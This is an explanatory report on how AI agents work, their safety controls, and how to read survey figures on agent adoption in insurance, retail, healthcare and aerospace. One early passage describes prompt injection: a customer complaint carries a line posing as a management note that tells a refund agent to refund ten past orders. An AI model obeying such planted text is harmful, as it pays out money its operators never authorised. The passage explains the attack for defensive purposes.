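# AI agents in insurance, retail, healthcare, aerospace and defence: expected adoption and safety

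## What an AI agent is and what it means to adopt one

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change something outside the conversation. It might send an email, alter a customer's record or pay a bill. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Rise of agentic AI* (2025), a survey report from the consultancy Capgemini's Research Institute, gives two early commercial examples: OpenAI's Operator, which fills in web forms and orders groceries, and Devin, which writes and deploys software.

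Surveys suggest that executives in insurance and retail expect more of agents than executives in healthcare, aerospace and defence do. The surveys are hard to interpret, partly because respondents do not all mean the same thing by "agent". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says there is no agreed definition. So does the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency.

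### A refund drafted and a refund paid

When a customer complains to an online shop that a £40 kettle arrived broken, the shop might use an AI assistant, an AI system that answers or drafts on request and leaves the action to a person. The assistant reads the complaint and drafts an apology with a proposed refund. A clerk reads the draft, opens the payment system and pays. If the assistant has misread the order and proposed £400, the clerk has a fair chance of noticing because they have to type the amount.

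An agent built on the same model is told to resolve the complaint and given access to the shop's systems. It looks up the order, checks the returns policy, issues the refund and emails the customer, without anyone typing in the number. If the agent makes the same misreading, the shop loses £360, and the first person to find out is the customer, who has little reason to report it.

The agent works in a cycle. The model receives the goal and writes a plan. It then produces a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 5512". Ordinary software around the model executes the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and everything before it, then picks the next step, and the cycle repeats until it reaches the goal, gives up or asks a person. A tool usually works through an API, a channel that one program offers to another. Where an old system has no API, OpenAI's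 *A practical guide to building agents* suggests letting the model operate the screen as a person would. The agent can then do more or less anything a person can do at that computer.

An agent can make new errors in each turn of the cycle. IMDA lists a wrong plan, a call to a tool that does not exist, and a call to a real tool with the wrong input. Where several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. In IMDA's example, a made-up inventory figure leads other agents to order too much or too little.

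The cycle also lets outsiders slip instructions into the material an agent reads. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes this attack, called prompt injection, as untrusted text that enters the system and tries to override its instructions. The kettle complaint is untrusted text, and it could include a line made to look like a note from the shop's management, telling the agent to refund the customer's last ten orders as well. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions come from the shop.

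### Permissions set the size of the loss

The damage an error or attack can do depends on the agent's authorized scope, meaning the systems, data and actions it has permission to use. An agent that can only read a shop's order database cannot pay anyone. An agent that can pay up to £50 per refund, and make up to 200 refunds a day, can lose the shop at most £10,000 a day. As long as separate software enforces both limits, that ceiling holds whatever goes wrong inside the model. This is among the easiest safety evidence for a company to get, because nobody has to understand the model.

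IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and says users should not be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI advises that agents hand high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person.

An agent's scope is separate from its autonomy, which is how much it may do without a person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) illustrate the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has high autonomy because it can run all day without supervision, but it can do very little. An agent that has a dozen powerful tools but stops to consult its user has wider scope and less autonomy. They argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that it does not simply follow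 from how capable the model is.

### Capgemini's six levels

Capgemini Research Institute grades autonomy from 0 to 5, using a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. The last column of the table below applies each level to the shop.

| Level | Name | What people still do | The refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No agent involvement | Everything | A clerk reads, decides and pays |
| 1 | AI-assisted | Most of the work, with help from software that always gives the same output for the same input | A fixed rule fills in the refund form |
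| 2 | AI-augmented decision-making | Keep control and decide, with recommendations to hand | The system recommends £40 and the clerk pays |
| 3 | AI-integrated | Delegate certain areas and stay actively involved | The agent pays for broken goods while the clerk runs the desk |
| 4 | Independent operation | Step in when the agents ask | Agents pay and pass odd cases to the clerk |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | Set goals, monitor, check compliance | Agents run the desk and a manager reads the reports |

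By the definitions above, level 1 is plain automation, and the refund system at level 2 is an assistant because a person still takes the action. Capgemini largely acknowledges this, writing that many organisations claiming to implement agents have systems only slightly more advanced than assistants. At the other end of the scale, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, although taxonomies include them. The commercially interesting systems are at levels 3 and 4.

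### Approving, watching and ceasing to look

Somewhere between level 2 and level 4, the clerk's job changes from approving refunds to monitoring them. Human approval, which engineers often call a human in the loop, means that a person must agree before the agent's action takes effect, so the clerk clicks "pay" on each refund. Under human monitoring, or a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene, so the clerk scans a list of payments that have already gone out. Monitoring prevents harm only if the clerk can step in before the payment leaves or get the money back afterwards. IMDA would therefore keep human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and for anything unusual.

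Approval is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA warns that this bias is strongest where the system has performed reliably in the past. A clerk who has approved 500 correct refunds is unlikely to read the 501st with much care, so improving the agent tends to weaken the check on it. IMDA recommends short, readable approval requests, training in how agents typically fail, and regular audits of the approvers. A shop could audit a clerk by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many the clerk catches. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026 and added case studies that address automation bias, among other problems.

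Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent. That may be right, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Many of the interruptions were about getting the work done, and they don't show that users would catch a harmful action in time.

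Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 individual tool calls by its business customers' agents and other users of its programming interface. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls, looked irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the averages are weak evidence about agents in a pharmacy or a claims department.

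### Who counts as an adopter

Companies tend to adopt agents in stages. They explore the idea, run a pilot (a limited trial before general use), and then scale, which means extending the system into regular use. Surveys divide these stages differently. Capgemini Research Institute offered executives six answers: no interest, exploring, considering a trial within six to twelve months, piloting, implementation "at partial scale" and implementation "at scale". Partial scale means that several agents are available to a select group of users within one function, unit or location. At scale means that several agents are generally available within a function, or that more than one function has them. Neither definition clearly covers a company where every employee uses the same single agent.

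The definition of an agent matters even more. Capgemini allows that agents "can be built on AI or non-AI systems". *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the latest annual survey from the consultancy McKinsey, asked only about systems that run on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously. Capgemini describes a US consumer health organisation with around 70 "simple agents" that approve expense reports, analyse bills and trigger the reordering of stock. By Capgemini's definition, this company is an adopter. But if a fixed rule triggers the reordering, such as ordering 500 units when stock falls below 100, that program isn't an agent by McKinsey's definition. If all 70 are like that, the company could answer both surveys truthfully in the same month and be counted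 as an adopter in one and a non-adopter in the other.

Adoption figures also depend on whether they count use anywhere in an organisation or within a single business function. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, which Revenue Hub reposted, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling an agent somewhere, but McKinsey (2025) found that no more than 10% were doing so in any single function. Comparisons over time are difficult too, because the definition of use changes. McKinsey's chart of AI use since 2017 uses four definitions, starting with AI in a core part of the business or at scale in 2017 and ending with regular use in at least one function in 2025 and 2026.

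### How much testing is enough

None of these stages establishes whether a system is safe. To establish that, a company needs assurance, which is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use must be stated because evidence that an agent can refund kettles does not show that it can refund flights. Two calculations help in judging such evidence, and both rest on an assumption that people often forget.

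An agent that rarely fails at any single step can still fail often at a long task. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all of them succeed is pⁿ. When p is 99%, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 50-step task about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). For a 50-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

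Steps in a real task are rarely independent. One confusing returns policy may cause five errors in the same task and none in the next hundred tasks. When failures cluster like this, more tasks finish without errors than pⁿ predicts. If each step still succeeds 99% of the time on average, the success rate for a 20-step task can be anywhere from 80%, if no two failures occur in the same task, to 99%, if all the steps always fail together. For 50 steps, the range is 50% to 99%. An agent that notices a failed step and retries it can also succeed more often than pⁿ predicts. The formula is useful as a warning that small error rates can add up over many steps, but it doesn't reliably predict the success rate of a whole task, which can only be measured by testing whole tasks.

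The other calculation concerns tests that find nothing wrong. Say the shop tries its agent on n refunds and sees no failure. The true failure rate f need not be zero, since a run of good luck would look the same. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

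For small f, ln(1 − f) is approximately −f, which gives f ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 refunds without a failure, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails at most about 1% of the time. If the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month, that rate would still allow 100 bad ones. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the shop would need about three million trials without a failure.

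An agent that completes 300 single steps without a failure could still have a 1% failure rate per step. If the steps are independent, an agent with that rate would fail nearly one in five 20-step tasks.

The assumption most likely to fail is again that the trials are independent, and when it fails, the system usually looks more reliable than it is. For example, 300 rewordings of one complaint are closer to one trial than to 300. The trials also have to resemble the agent's future work, so the old results may no longer hold after a new model version or a change in returns policy. The calculation barely applies to prompt injection, because an attacker searches for a message that works and then sends it many times, rather than drawing cases at random.

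### Where the sectors differ

Uses of agents differ most plainly in whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. If an agent overpays a refund, the shop can ask for the money back or write it off, but a tablet can't be taken back once a patient has swallowed it. Human monitoring may be enough for reversible actions, but irreversible ones need a person or a hard limit that can stop them beforehand.

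At a given failure rate, an agent that takes more actions produces more failures, but also more evidence of what that rate is. If an insurer's agent handles 100,000 claims and fails once in a thousand, the insurer should expect 100 failures. It also has enough claims to measure the rate and track how it changes. A military planning system that staff use for real operations a few times a year produces few failures, but also almost no evidence of how often it fails.

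It also matters who is harmed by an agent's mistake. If the refund agent overpays, the shop loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to look for the fault. An insurer whose agent wrongly refuses a claim saves money at the claimant's expense, and the error may not show up in the insurer's figures unless the claimant complains.

Industries also differ in who must approve a system before use. A retailer can usually start using a refund agent without outside approval and learn from what happens, but an aircraft maker must provide evidence that its system is safe and get a certificate from an aviation authority before the system carries passengers.

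## The survey that ranked the sectors, and what it asked

Retail executives might well expect more from agents than executives at aircraft makers do, if retailers can start using them without outside approval and aircraft makers can't. Figures in the trade press in 2025 seemed to support this. Digitalisation World's *AI agents go mainstream* said adoption was "most likely to soar" in insurance and retail, where 85% and 81% of executives saw agents as the leading technology trend, compared with around 60% in healthcare, aerospace and defence. Entrepreneur India's *Indian Businesses Lead the Charge in AI Agent Adoption* used the same numbers to put insurance, retail and government services at the front of the "adoption curve".

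The numbers come from a single chart in Capgemini Research Institute's *Top tech trends of 2025*, published in January 2025. The chart ranks sectors by how many executives considered agents important. It doesn't show how many companies used agents or planned to.

### Three picks from a list of seven

In October 2024, Capgemini Research Institute surveyed 1,500 senior executives in 12 countries, all at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. About 8% of them, or roughly 125 people, came from each of 12 sectors. The institute sorted more than 60 technologies into eight domains, such as cybersecurity, sustainability, and AI and data. Only the 856 executives who follow the AI and data domain answered the question about agents.

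The institute gives the sample size beneath the chart, but not the wording of the question. The caption describes the result as the share of executives ranking agents "as one of the top 3 trends in the AI and data domain". An appendix lists the seven technologies in that domain: agents, multimodal AI (text, images and sound together), hybrid and edge AI (edge AI runs on a local device instead of in a data centre), machine learning with quantum computers, AI-driven automation and robotics, AI-driven personalisation, and AI-driven user interfaces.

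The institute also published a top five for each sector across all eight domains, with joint lists for banking and insurance, for retail and consumer products, and for telecom and high tech. The two measures sometimes differ.

| Sector | Ranked agents in the top three for AI and data | Agents in the sector's overall top five |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 85% | Yes |
| Retail | 81% | Yes |
| Consumer products | 75% | Yes |
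| Government and public services | 74% | No |
| Banking | 71% | Yes |
| Energy and utilities | 71% | Yes |
| Telecom | 68% | No |
| Industrial manufacturing | 67% | Yes |
| Automotive | 61% | Yes |
| Life sciences and healthcare | 61% | Yes |
| High tech | 59% | No |
| Aerospace and defence | 59% | No |

Healthcare has a modest score in the first column, yet agents made its overall top five, alongside gene editing and cell therapy. High tech, the sector that builds agents, shares last place with aerospace and defence, so a low score probably doesn't mean that a sector is unlikely to adopt them.

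An executive who picked three of the seven technologies at random would include agents 43% of the time (3/7), so 59% still shows some enthusiasm. Because executives could pick only three, an aerospace executive who thinks highly of agents, but more highly of robotics, edge AI and multimodal AI, would leave agents out. Insurers have little use for robots, so agents face less competition for their three picks. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with the chart.

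The definition may also have lowered some scores. The list described agents as systems that perform specific tasks "without human intervention". A hospital executive who planned to buy an agent, but only one that required human approval, could reasonably have left that option unselected.

### About 60 insurers and 42 aerospace executives

If the 856 executives were split evenly among the sectors, about 71 answered in each. The highest figure, 85% for insurance, would then represent about 60 people, and the lowest, 59% for aerospace and defence, about 42, a difference of 18 people.

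Chance alone could produce much of the 26-point gap between the highest and lowest sectors. If agents were equally popular everywhere, at 70%, a sample of 71 would typically miss the true figure by about 5.4 points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 71) ≈ 0.054), and the highest and lowest of 12 such samples would differ by about 18 points on average. A gap of 26 points or more would occur only about one time in thirty. So there is probably some real difference between sectors, but their order is much less certain, and the four-point gap between insurance and retail is too small to show that the two differ.

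This calculation assumes that the executives' answers are independent, which they may not be. The web page for Capgemini's *Top Tech Trends of 2025* lists 668 organisations for the 1,500 executives, an average of more than two each, and colleagues tend to share views. Sogeti, a Capgemini subsidiary, reports 1,965 organisations for the same research. That is more than the number of executives, so it probably includes the employers of 500 investors whom Capgemini surveyed separately.

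### How importance became adoption

Capgemini Research Institute looked for technologies that would have a significant impact in 2025. It defined impact as one or more of six things: widespread adoption, economic growth, better quality of life, greater efficiency, solutions to global challenges, or substantial investment. An insurance executive could therefore rank agents first because investors were investing heavily in start-ups or because she expected her competitors to use agents, even if she had no budget, start date or project of her own.

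In a separate question, the institute asked the same 856 people about their organisations' plans. For 2025, 15% expected their organisation to adopt agents completely, 36% expected partial scaling, 30% expected a proof of concept with a few uses, and 19% expected to be still researching. The text gives the share expecting partial scaling for only four sectors: 45% in industrial manufacturing, 43% in retail, 43% in high tech and 40% in banking. Retail and high tech have the same share here, although they are 22 points apart in the ranking.

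These four figures appear in a paragraph two pages after a complete league table of sectors, which made a better story for a journalist who wanted to know which sectors would adopt agents first. The table is also in a chapter about the rise of agents, close to a claim that 82% of companies planned to integrate them within one to three years. That 82% came from a different Capgemini study, but Digitalisation World combined it with the 51% planning to scale in 2025, as if adoption would rise from 51% to 82%.

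Other details changed in reports of the survey. "Top three" became "leading", although only 32% of executives across all sectors ranked agents first. Entrepreneur India attributed the global results, 70% of executives and 85% of investors, to Indian executives and venture capitalists.

Capgemini's later research gives a different order. The Luxembourg business magazine Merkur, summarising a Capgemini report of June 2025, lists the top five industries adopting agents as high tech, industrial manufacturing, consumer products, energy and utilities, and pharma and healthcare. Insurance and retail are missing, while high tech and healthcare, which were near the bottom of the January ranking, are included.

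### What companies had in April 2025

Capgemini Research Institute asked about actual use in April 2025, in the survey behind *Rise of agentic AI*. About 1,500 executives in 14 countries, again at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, chose the statement that best described "the current state of adoption of AI agents in your organization". Two per cent said their organisation had agents at scale, 12% at partial scale and 23% in pilots. Another 31% were considering a trial or deployment within six to twelve months, 30% had started exploring, and 1% weren't interested.

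In October, 51% of respondents expected to be scaling agents during 2025, and the following April 14% of respondents in a similar survey were doing so. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different people and worded the stages differently, and companies still had eight months to catch up. But the April figure probably overstates use among large companies in general, because the institute only included organisations that had already started to explore agents. Capgemini's *Banks and insurers deploy AI agents to fight fraud and process applications* (2025) reported that 10% of banks and insurers had agents at scale that November.

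*Rise of agentic AI* also forecasts that agents at level 3 (semi-autonomous) or above on Capgemini's six-level scale will run 15% of business processes within a year and 25% by 2028. These figures come from 600 executives in business functions such as finance and sales, whom the institute asked how they "would prefer to allocate" work between people and agents. The forecast therefore reflects managers' preferences, which often aren't met.

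Even the adoption these executives wanted was cautious. For the next 12 months, they wanted no agent involvement in 45% of processes and full autonomy in 2%. For one to three years ahead, they wanted no involvement in 30% and full autonomy in 4%.

### The fall in trust

Executives also became warier of full autonomy. In mid-2024, 43% agreed that they could trust a fully autonomous agent for enterprise use. In April 2025, the share had fallen to 27%, according to a chart by Capgemini Research Institute. The text on the page before the chart gives 22% without explanation, but this is probably a mistake, because the executive summary and a July 2025 press release on Sogeti's website both give 27%.

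Agreement with more modest claims also fell. The share who thought agents would significantly improve customer service dropped from 64% to 50%. Some of this may come from a change in the sample, which covered organisations at least exploring generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in 2024 and organisations exploring agents in 2025. But one would expect people already working on agents to be keener on them, so the change makes the fall harder to dismiss.

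In the institute's own data, 47% of organisations that had implemented agents reported above-average trust, compared with 37% of those still exploring them. If anything, this counts against the institute's suggestion that trust fell because of experience with agents, which it based on trust falling while adoption rose. Using agents may build trust, or companies that trust agents may be more likely to deploy them. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but neither supports the idea that the loss of trust came from users.

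### Aerospace and defence companies do use AI

Aerospace and defence companies seem to be among the quicker adopters of generative AI, although the January ranking might suggest that they are slow with AI generally. For *Harnessing the value of AI* (2025), Capgemini Research Institute surveyed 1,100 leaders in May and June 2025 and compared sectors by the share of organisations that had generative AI running in at least some functions or locations. Telecom, consumer products, and aerospace and defence came top, each at 40% or more. Every other sector, including retail and financial services, was at 33% or less. Capgemini's *Six in 10 organizations expect AI to be an active team member* describes the top three sectors as "leading the charge".

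With about 90 organisations per sector on average, a seven-point lead over the next sector could be due to chance. The chart is better evidence that aerospace and defence companies aren't far behind other sectors than that they are ahead. It also counts any use of generative AI, so an aircraft maker would qualify if its engineers drafted documents with an assistant, even if it kept agents away from its aircraft.

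In the Capgemini Research Institute's October 2024 survey, 86% of aerospace and defence executives believed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks at a human level, would reach maturity by 2030. High tech had the next highest share, at 77%. The aerospace and defence executives' overall top five technologies included AI for software engineering and AI for cybersecurity.

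### How far to trust a seller's survey

Capgemini sells advice on AI and builds AI systems, so it gains when executives believe their competitors are moving quickly. In an April 2025 survey, Capgemini Research Institute found that 62% of data and AI executives wanted to work with software providers and system integrators to implement agents, and Capgemini is a system integrator.

The commercial interest shows most in the forecasts. The first key finding in *Rise of agentic AI* is Capgemini's estimate that agents could generate up to $450 billion in economic value by 2028. One input is the rise from 15% to 25% in the share of processes at level 3 or above, which is the preference of those 600 executives. The institute then assumes that companies with scaled agents achieve half of the benefits they expect and that all others achieve a tenth. It discloses these steps in an appendix, but nobody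 has observed either fraction.

The adoption figures are more credible because they are low, which doesn't help a company selling agents, and because the institute published the fall in trust alongside them. The institute was also surprised by how fast adoption seemed to be growing, so in May 2025 it asked 901 of the respondents again to check that they had meant agents and not AI assistants. The answers barely changed, with 2% reporting agents at full scale, 13% at partial scale and 25% in pilots.

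That check shows that people answered consistently, but not that their answers were right, because nobody inspected the systems. An executive who called an assistant an agent in April could easily do so again in May. Every respondent was responsible for at least one agent project, and 44% were accountable for its success, which gave them a reason to describe a pilot favourably. The institute offers the findings only as "directional guidance".

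The January ranking is less well supported. The survey's methodology describes no follow-up, and one would have achieved little, because an executive's opinion about which technologies matter can't be checked against a fact. A sector comparison needs to start from what companies are already running. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* does this in a chart that shows, by industry and business function, the share of respondents whose agents have reached the scaling phase.

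## What companies in each sector reported by 2026

That chart came from a mid-2025 survey. McKinsey repeated it between 4 May and 8 June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and published new figures for the same 11 business functions. The clearest change was at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, where Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

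### Company size can look like a sector difference

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2026 survey had 595 respondents at large organisations, and even if the 2025 survey had only 400, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about six points. Most of the increase seems to have come from companies that had been experimenting with agents, whose share fell from 25% to 16%. The share of large organisations with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%.

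Large companies also have more places where an agent might be in use, and one is enough for a company to be counted. If every department had a 5% chance of scaling an agent, independently of the others, a company with ten departments would have a 40% chance of scaling at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a company with five would have a 23% chance. That is almost exactly the gap McKinsey found in 2026, even though every department in the example is equally likely to scale an agent. The number of departments wouldn't explain why only the large companies' figure changed during the year, so something else probably contributed.

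A difference in adoption between large and small companies can easily look like a difference between sectors. In a hypothetical survey, 40% of large companies and 22% of small ones are scaling agents, regardless of sector. If 70% of the insurers surveyed are large, 35% of insurers will report scaling (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 22). If only 20% of the retailers are large, the figure for retail will be 26%, nine points lower. McKinsey's report doesn't break down its sector figures by company size, so readers can't remove this effect.

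### Eleven functions in four sectors

The table below gives the percentage of respondents whose organisations were scaling agents in each function, with the number of respondents in brackets. "Payers and providers" are organisations that pay for care, such as health insurers, or deliver it, such as hospitals. Advanced manufacturing covers aerospace along with cars and semiconductors.

| Function | All sectors | Insurance (44) | Healthcare payers and providers (52) | Consumer goods and retail (128) | Advanced manufacturing (105) |
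|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 12 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| Knowledge management | 11 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Software engineering | 10 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 13 |
| Service operations | 9 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Product or service development | 9 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Marketing and sales | 8 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Human resources | 7 | 3 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
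| Supply chain and inventory | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Manufacturing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

McKinsey asked respondents about agents in a function only if their organisation regularly used AI there, but reported the answers as a share of all respondents in the sector. The human resources and strategy rows are doubtful because, according to an editing note left in the published file, a change to them "does not align with the source file". Healthcare's highest figure, 14%, is in the human resources row.

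The percentages in each column have the same base, so their sum is the average number of functions in which an organisation is scaling agents. This average is highest in advanced manufacturing, at 1.10, followed by consumer goods and retail at 0.87, insurance at 0.66 and healthcare at 0.61. The order is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Capgemini's 2025 ranking, which put insurance first and aerospace and defence last.

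Much of that gap arises because the sectors do different work; insurers, for example, have no factories in which to use agents. Excluding the two rows for supply chains and manufacturing and the two doubtful rows, the averages are 0.66 for advanced manufacturing, 0.61 for consumer goods and retail, 0.59 for insurance and 0.44 for healthcare. The first three are practically the same, and with 52 respondents, healthcare's lower figure could also be due to chance.

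### Six insurers out of 44

The insurance column shows how little a figure from a small sample can establish. The 14% for service operations, which would presumably include handling claims, corresponds to about six respondents out of 44. A 95% interval for the true share p contains every value for which a result of 13.6% (6/44) would be within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.136 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/44)

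The share of insurers scaling agents in service operations plausibly lies between about 6% and 27%. The real uncertainty is larger, because McKinsey weights respondents by their country's share of world GDP. A respondent from an under-represented country can count as several, so the effective sample is smaller than 44.

Some companies may also use agents where the table shows zero. None of the 52 healthcare respondents reported agents in their supply chains, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% (3/52), which could be many hospitals.

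Tinkoff and colleagues read the chart as evidence that organisations scale agents where the potential value is greatest for their industry. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, an article in the Australian trade press, reaches the same conclusion, noting that nearly every sector has one or two functions well above its baseline. But with 11 functions and a few dozen respondents, a peak is likely to appear by chance. If the true rate among insurers were 6% in every function, and the answers were independent, at least one function would still have six or more respondents scaling agents about 40% of the time.

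The interpretation fits the two larger groups better. Consumer goods and retail is highest in marketing and sales, at 15%, compared with 4% for advanced manufacturing. In manufacturing itself, consumer goods and retail is at 5% and advanced manufacturing is at 14%. A gap as large as either of these would occur by chance less than one time in 50, and both gaps are where one would expect them. They are the chart's best evidence that sectors use agents differently, rather than using more or fewer of them.

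### Insurers in 2025 and 2026

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same definition of an agent as the next year's edition, so the two should be comparable. In 2025, insurers led all industries in using agents for marketing and sales, at 20%, but were at only 2% in service operations. A year later, the figures were 9% for marketing and sales and 14% for service operations. This change does not necessarily mean that insurers tried agents on sales, lost interest, and moved them to claims.

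A fall as large as the one in marketing, from about 16 of 80 respondents to four of 44, would occur by chance roughly one time in nine. The rise in service operations, from about two of 80 to six of 44, would occur by chance around one time in 40. However, the chart covers 11 functions in 12 industries, so even if nothing had changed, about three of its 132 comparisons should look as unusual as the rise in service operations. Insurers may well have moved agents into claims, but these two surveys aren't good evidence of it.

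Singla and colleagues named healthcare as one of the three industries where respondents most often reported using agents, after technology and media and telecoms. Its highest figure in 2025 was 14%, for knowledge management, which fell to 6% in 2026. The drop could be due to chance (about one time in eight), and McKinsey relabelled the group from "healthcare" to "healthcare payers and providers", which may have changed who was in it. Either way, a sector's place near the top in 2025 didn't predict its place in 2026.

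The sizes of the 2025 samples are also somewhat uncertain. Notes beneath two charts in the same report give different numbers of insurers (80 and 61) and healthcare respondents (129 and 101), and the report does not explain the differences.

Only the technology industry's lead is clearly stable. In software engineering, 24% of technology respondents were scaling agents in 2025 and 31% in 2026, from samples of more than 200 in both years.

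### Surveys that combine banks and insurers

KPMG surveyed 2,110 senior executives in 20 countries and territories in February and March 2026 for its *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). In industrial manufacturing and automotive, 20% said their organisations were scaling agents across functions, compared with 18% in consumer and retail, 18% in financial services and 16% in healthcare. KPMG doesn't give sample sizes by sector, but if its eight sectors were equally large, each would have about 264 respondents, and a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

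The text of KPMG's report suggests larger differences between sectors than its tables do. KPMG describes healthcare as at an earlier stage than other sectors, but 22% of healthcare organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise, the same as in industrial manufacturing, and 62% said AI was delivering meaningful value, slightly more than in manufacturing, retail or finance. KPMG also calls retail's confidence in its workforce, at 19%, one of the lowest levels of any sector, but only two of the other seven sectors in its table are higher.

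KPMG includes insurers in its financial services group, and the group's figure may make them look more advanced than they are, because banks seem to be further ahead. In McKinsey's 2026 chart, banks and other financial institutions match or exceed insurers in all 11 functions. In IT, for example, they are at 17% and insurers are at 7%.

The survey with the most striking sector gap has the same problem. In March 2026, PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, surveyed 60 senior technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. It divided them equally among financial services and insurance, healthcare, and media and advertising. PYMNTS listed 75 tasks and counted a task as highly adopted if at least half of a sector's firms used AI for it. Finance and insurance had 27 highly adopted tasks, media had 16 and healthcare had 10.

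These figures cover any use of AI, not just agents. They would include a credit-scoring model that an insurer or bank has run for 15 years, and credit risk assessment is one of the sector's most common uses, at 60%.

The cut-off also exaggerates the gap. With 20 firms in a sector, a task counts only if at least ten of them use AI for it. Suppose the true share of firms using AI for each of the 75 tasks were 44% in finance and 36% in healthcare. On average, about 28 tasks would reach the cut-off in finance and about 11 in healthcare, so an eight-point difference in use could appear as about 2.5 times as many tasks. The same 20 people also answered for every task, so if PYMNTS recruited a few bankers who were unusually keen on AI, they would have raised the figure for many tasks.

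Adoption also varied widely between uses within a sector. In healthcare, 60% of executives reported using customer service chatbots, the most common use, while only one executive (5%) reported using AI to coordinate a patient's progress through care. PYMNTS attributes healthcare's shorter list of uses to fragmented data systems. This is plausible, and the fragmentation would hinder agents too, since an agent that has to look up a patient's record in four systems needs access to all four.

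### What companies expect, and who is in control

Deloitte, another consultancy, has the best figures on companies' plans to use agents. Its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and more senior staff directly involved in their companies' AI work, in August and September 2025. When asked to what extent their organisation was "utilizing agentic AI in its operations", 23% reported at least moderate use, and 74% expected at least moderate use within two years.

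A separate edition, Deloitte's *State of AI in the Consumer Industry* (2026), puts the figures for 963 consumer-industry respondents at 24% and 73%, almost identical to the averages. Deloitte says expected growth is similar across industries, except in technology, media and telecoms, where respondents expect notably more. Its results therefore show no sign of the unusually high hopes for agents that Capgemini's ranking suggested among retailers.

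There is good reason to doubt that three-quarters of companies will reach that point in two years. In 2025, McKinsey asked respondents whether AI would reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, and 32% expected it to. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, less than half the share that had expected it. Tinkoff and colleagues also analysed separately the 552 people who answered both surveys, and the results were the same. These forecasts were about staff numbers rather than agents, but they came from much the same kind of respondent.

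Few companies have the controls that widespread use of agents would require. Only 21% of Deloitte's respondents, and 20% of those in the consumer industry, said their organisation had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Far more of KPMG's respondents said they had the governance to manage AI's risks as it scales, from 53% in life sciences to 77% in technology, media and telecoms, with healthcare at 56% and industrial manufacturing at 67%. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because KPMG asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement about AI in general, whereas Deloitte asked about agents and about maturity. A company can have sound rules for AI assistants that draft letters without having any for agents that send them.

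The four surveys differ in what they count and in how they group the sectors.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Counts | Insurance | Aerospace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | 1,719 | Agents | Separate | Within advanced manufacturing |
| KPMG | February–March 2026 | 2,110 | Agents | With banks | Not named |
| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | 3,235 | Agents | Within financial services | Not named |
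| PYMNTS | March 2026 | 60 | Any AI | With banks | Not covered |

### Checks on what executives say

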